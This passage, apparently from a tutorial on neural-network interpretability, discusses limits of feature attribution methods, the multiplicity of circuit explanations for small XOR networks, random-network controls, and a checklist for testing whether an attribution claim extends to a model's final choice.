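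- The model could belong to a class flexible enough to combine any relevant behavior within the range with simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks are flexible enough.

Now suppose that the user looks only at the shares and has to decide between two behaviors, such as a rising and a falling score. Sensitivity is the chance of recognizing a falling score, and specificity the chance of recognizing a rising one, each for the least favorable model. The theorem states that

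$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it already reaches this limit. The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the input but have the same shares, as A and B do.

This is a worst-case result, and explanation methods might do better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used each method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

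The good deletion results on OLMoE are consistent with the theorem, because deletion measures the effect of removing a token, not of changing it slightly. Removing a token is closer to the change from the baseline that the shares divide. Nguyen also notes that the theorem doesn't cover integrated gradients on OLMoE, because the method isn't complete there. This is no reason to trust the method more, since the theorem doesn't show that incomplete methods will succeed.

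Bilodeau and colleagues propose to define the end task precisely and then test the model directly. To find out whether a model is sensitive to a feature, one can try n random values near the actual one and see whether the output changes. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the range has width δ, and the user wants to detect changes of at least ε, this test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

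$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^{n}$$

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five evaluations give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Reaching a sensitivity of over 90% for a ten-pixel watermark is calculated to take roughly 20,000 evaluations. Attribution can still be useful for deciding which features to test.

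### Several explanations of the same computation

Naming the task doesn't guarantee that only one explanation will fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether the inputs are 1 and 0 or 0 and 1.

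The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 that did so perfectly, and each circuit's units could be consistently interpreted as logical operations in an average of 536 ways. They then started from two algorithms instead and used a form of activation patching to test where the network might implement them. Both fit perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

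The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two units wide to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, presumably because it left fewer spare units.

These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because they include cases where the same algorithm fits different units. The networks are also tiny, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to language models. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets its user predict and control the model. It does matter when someone claims that the model works in one way and not another. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

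*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), also led by Méloux, takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The salmon appeared to respond because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper reports a similar effect in a language model with random weights, where a probe still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

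The paper recommends stating which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation are allowed and how to measure errors. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them or ask questions that tell them apart. They should also repeat the analysis on randomized networks. Twenty randomized networks are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, because if the result from the real network beats all 20, its p-value is 1/21.

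*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no complete ranking of strongly correlated features can be both faithful and stable. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin and the wall at the end of the level were strongly correlated.

### Extending a claim to another target

Suppose a developer finds that fur has the largest share of the lynx logit and wants to conclude that fur makes the toy classifier choose "lynx". The tests in this section can check the claim about the logit first and then the conclusion about the choice:

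1. **State both claims as predictions.** The first is that removing fur lowers the lynx logit more than removing tufts or snow does. The second is that removing fur makes the lynx less probable. Each prediction should specify the baseline and what stays fixed.
2. **Check that the method responds to the target.** Explain another class and repeat the analysis with random weights. If the shares barely change, the method cannot support either claim.
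3. **Test the original claim on its own target.** Delete the inputs in order of their shares and re-score the logit. Fur passes, because removing it lowers the logit by 2 and removing either of the others lowers it by 1.
4. **Make the same change and measure the new target.** Removing fur raises the lynx probability from 73% to 88%, so the second claim is false even though the first is true.
5. **If the second claim survives, try inputs where the usual cues come apart.** For a claim about snow, these would include lynxes on bare ground and cougars in snow.

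The fourth step needs a new measurement even when the two targets seem closely related. In the reward models discussed earlier, for instance, a component's contribution to the reward poorly predicted the effect of patching it.
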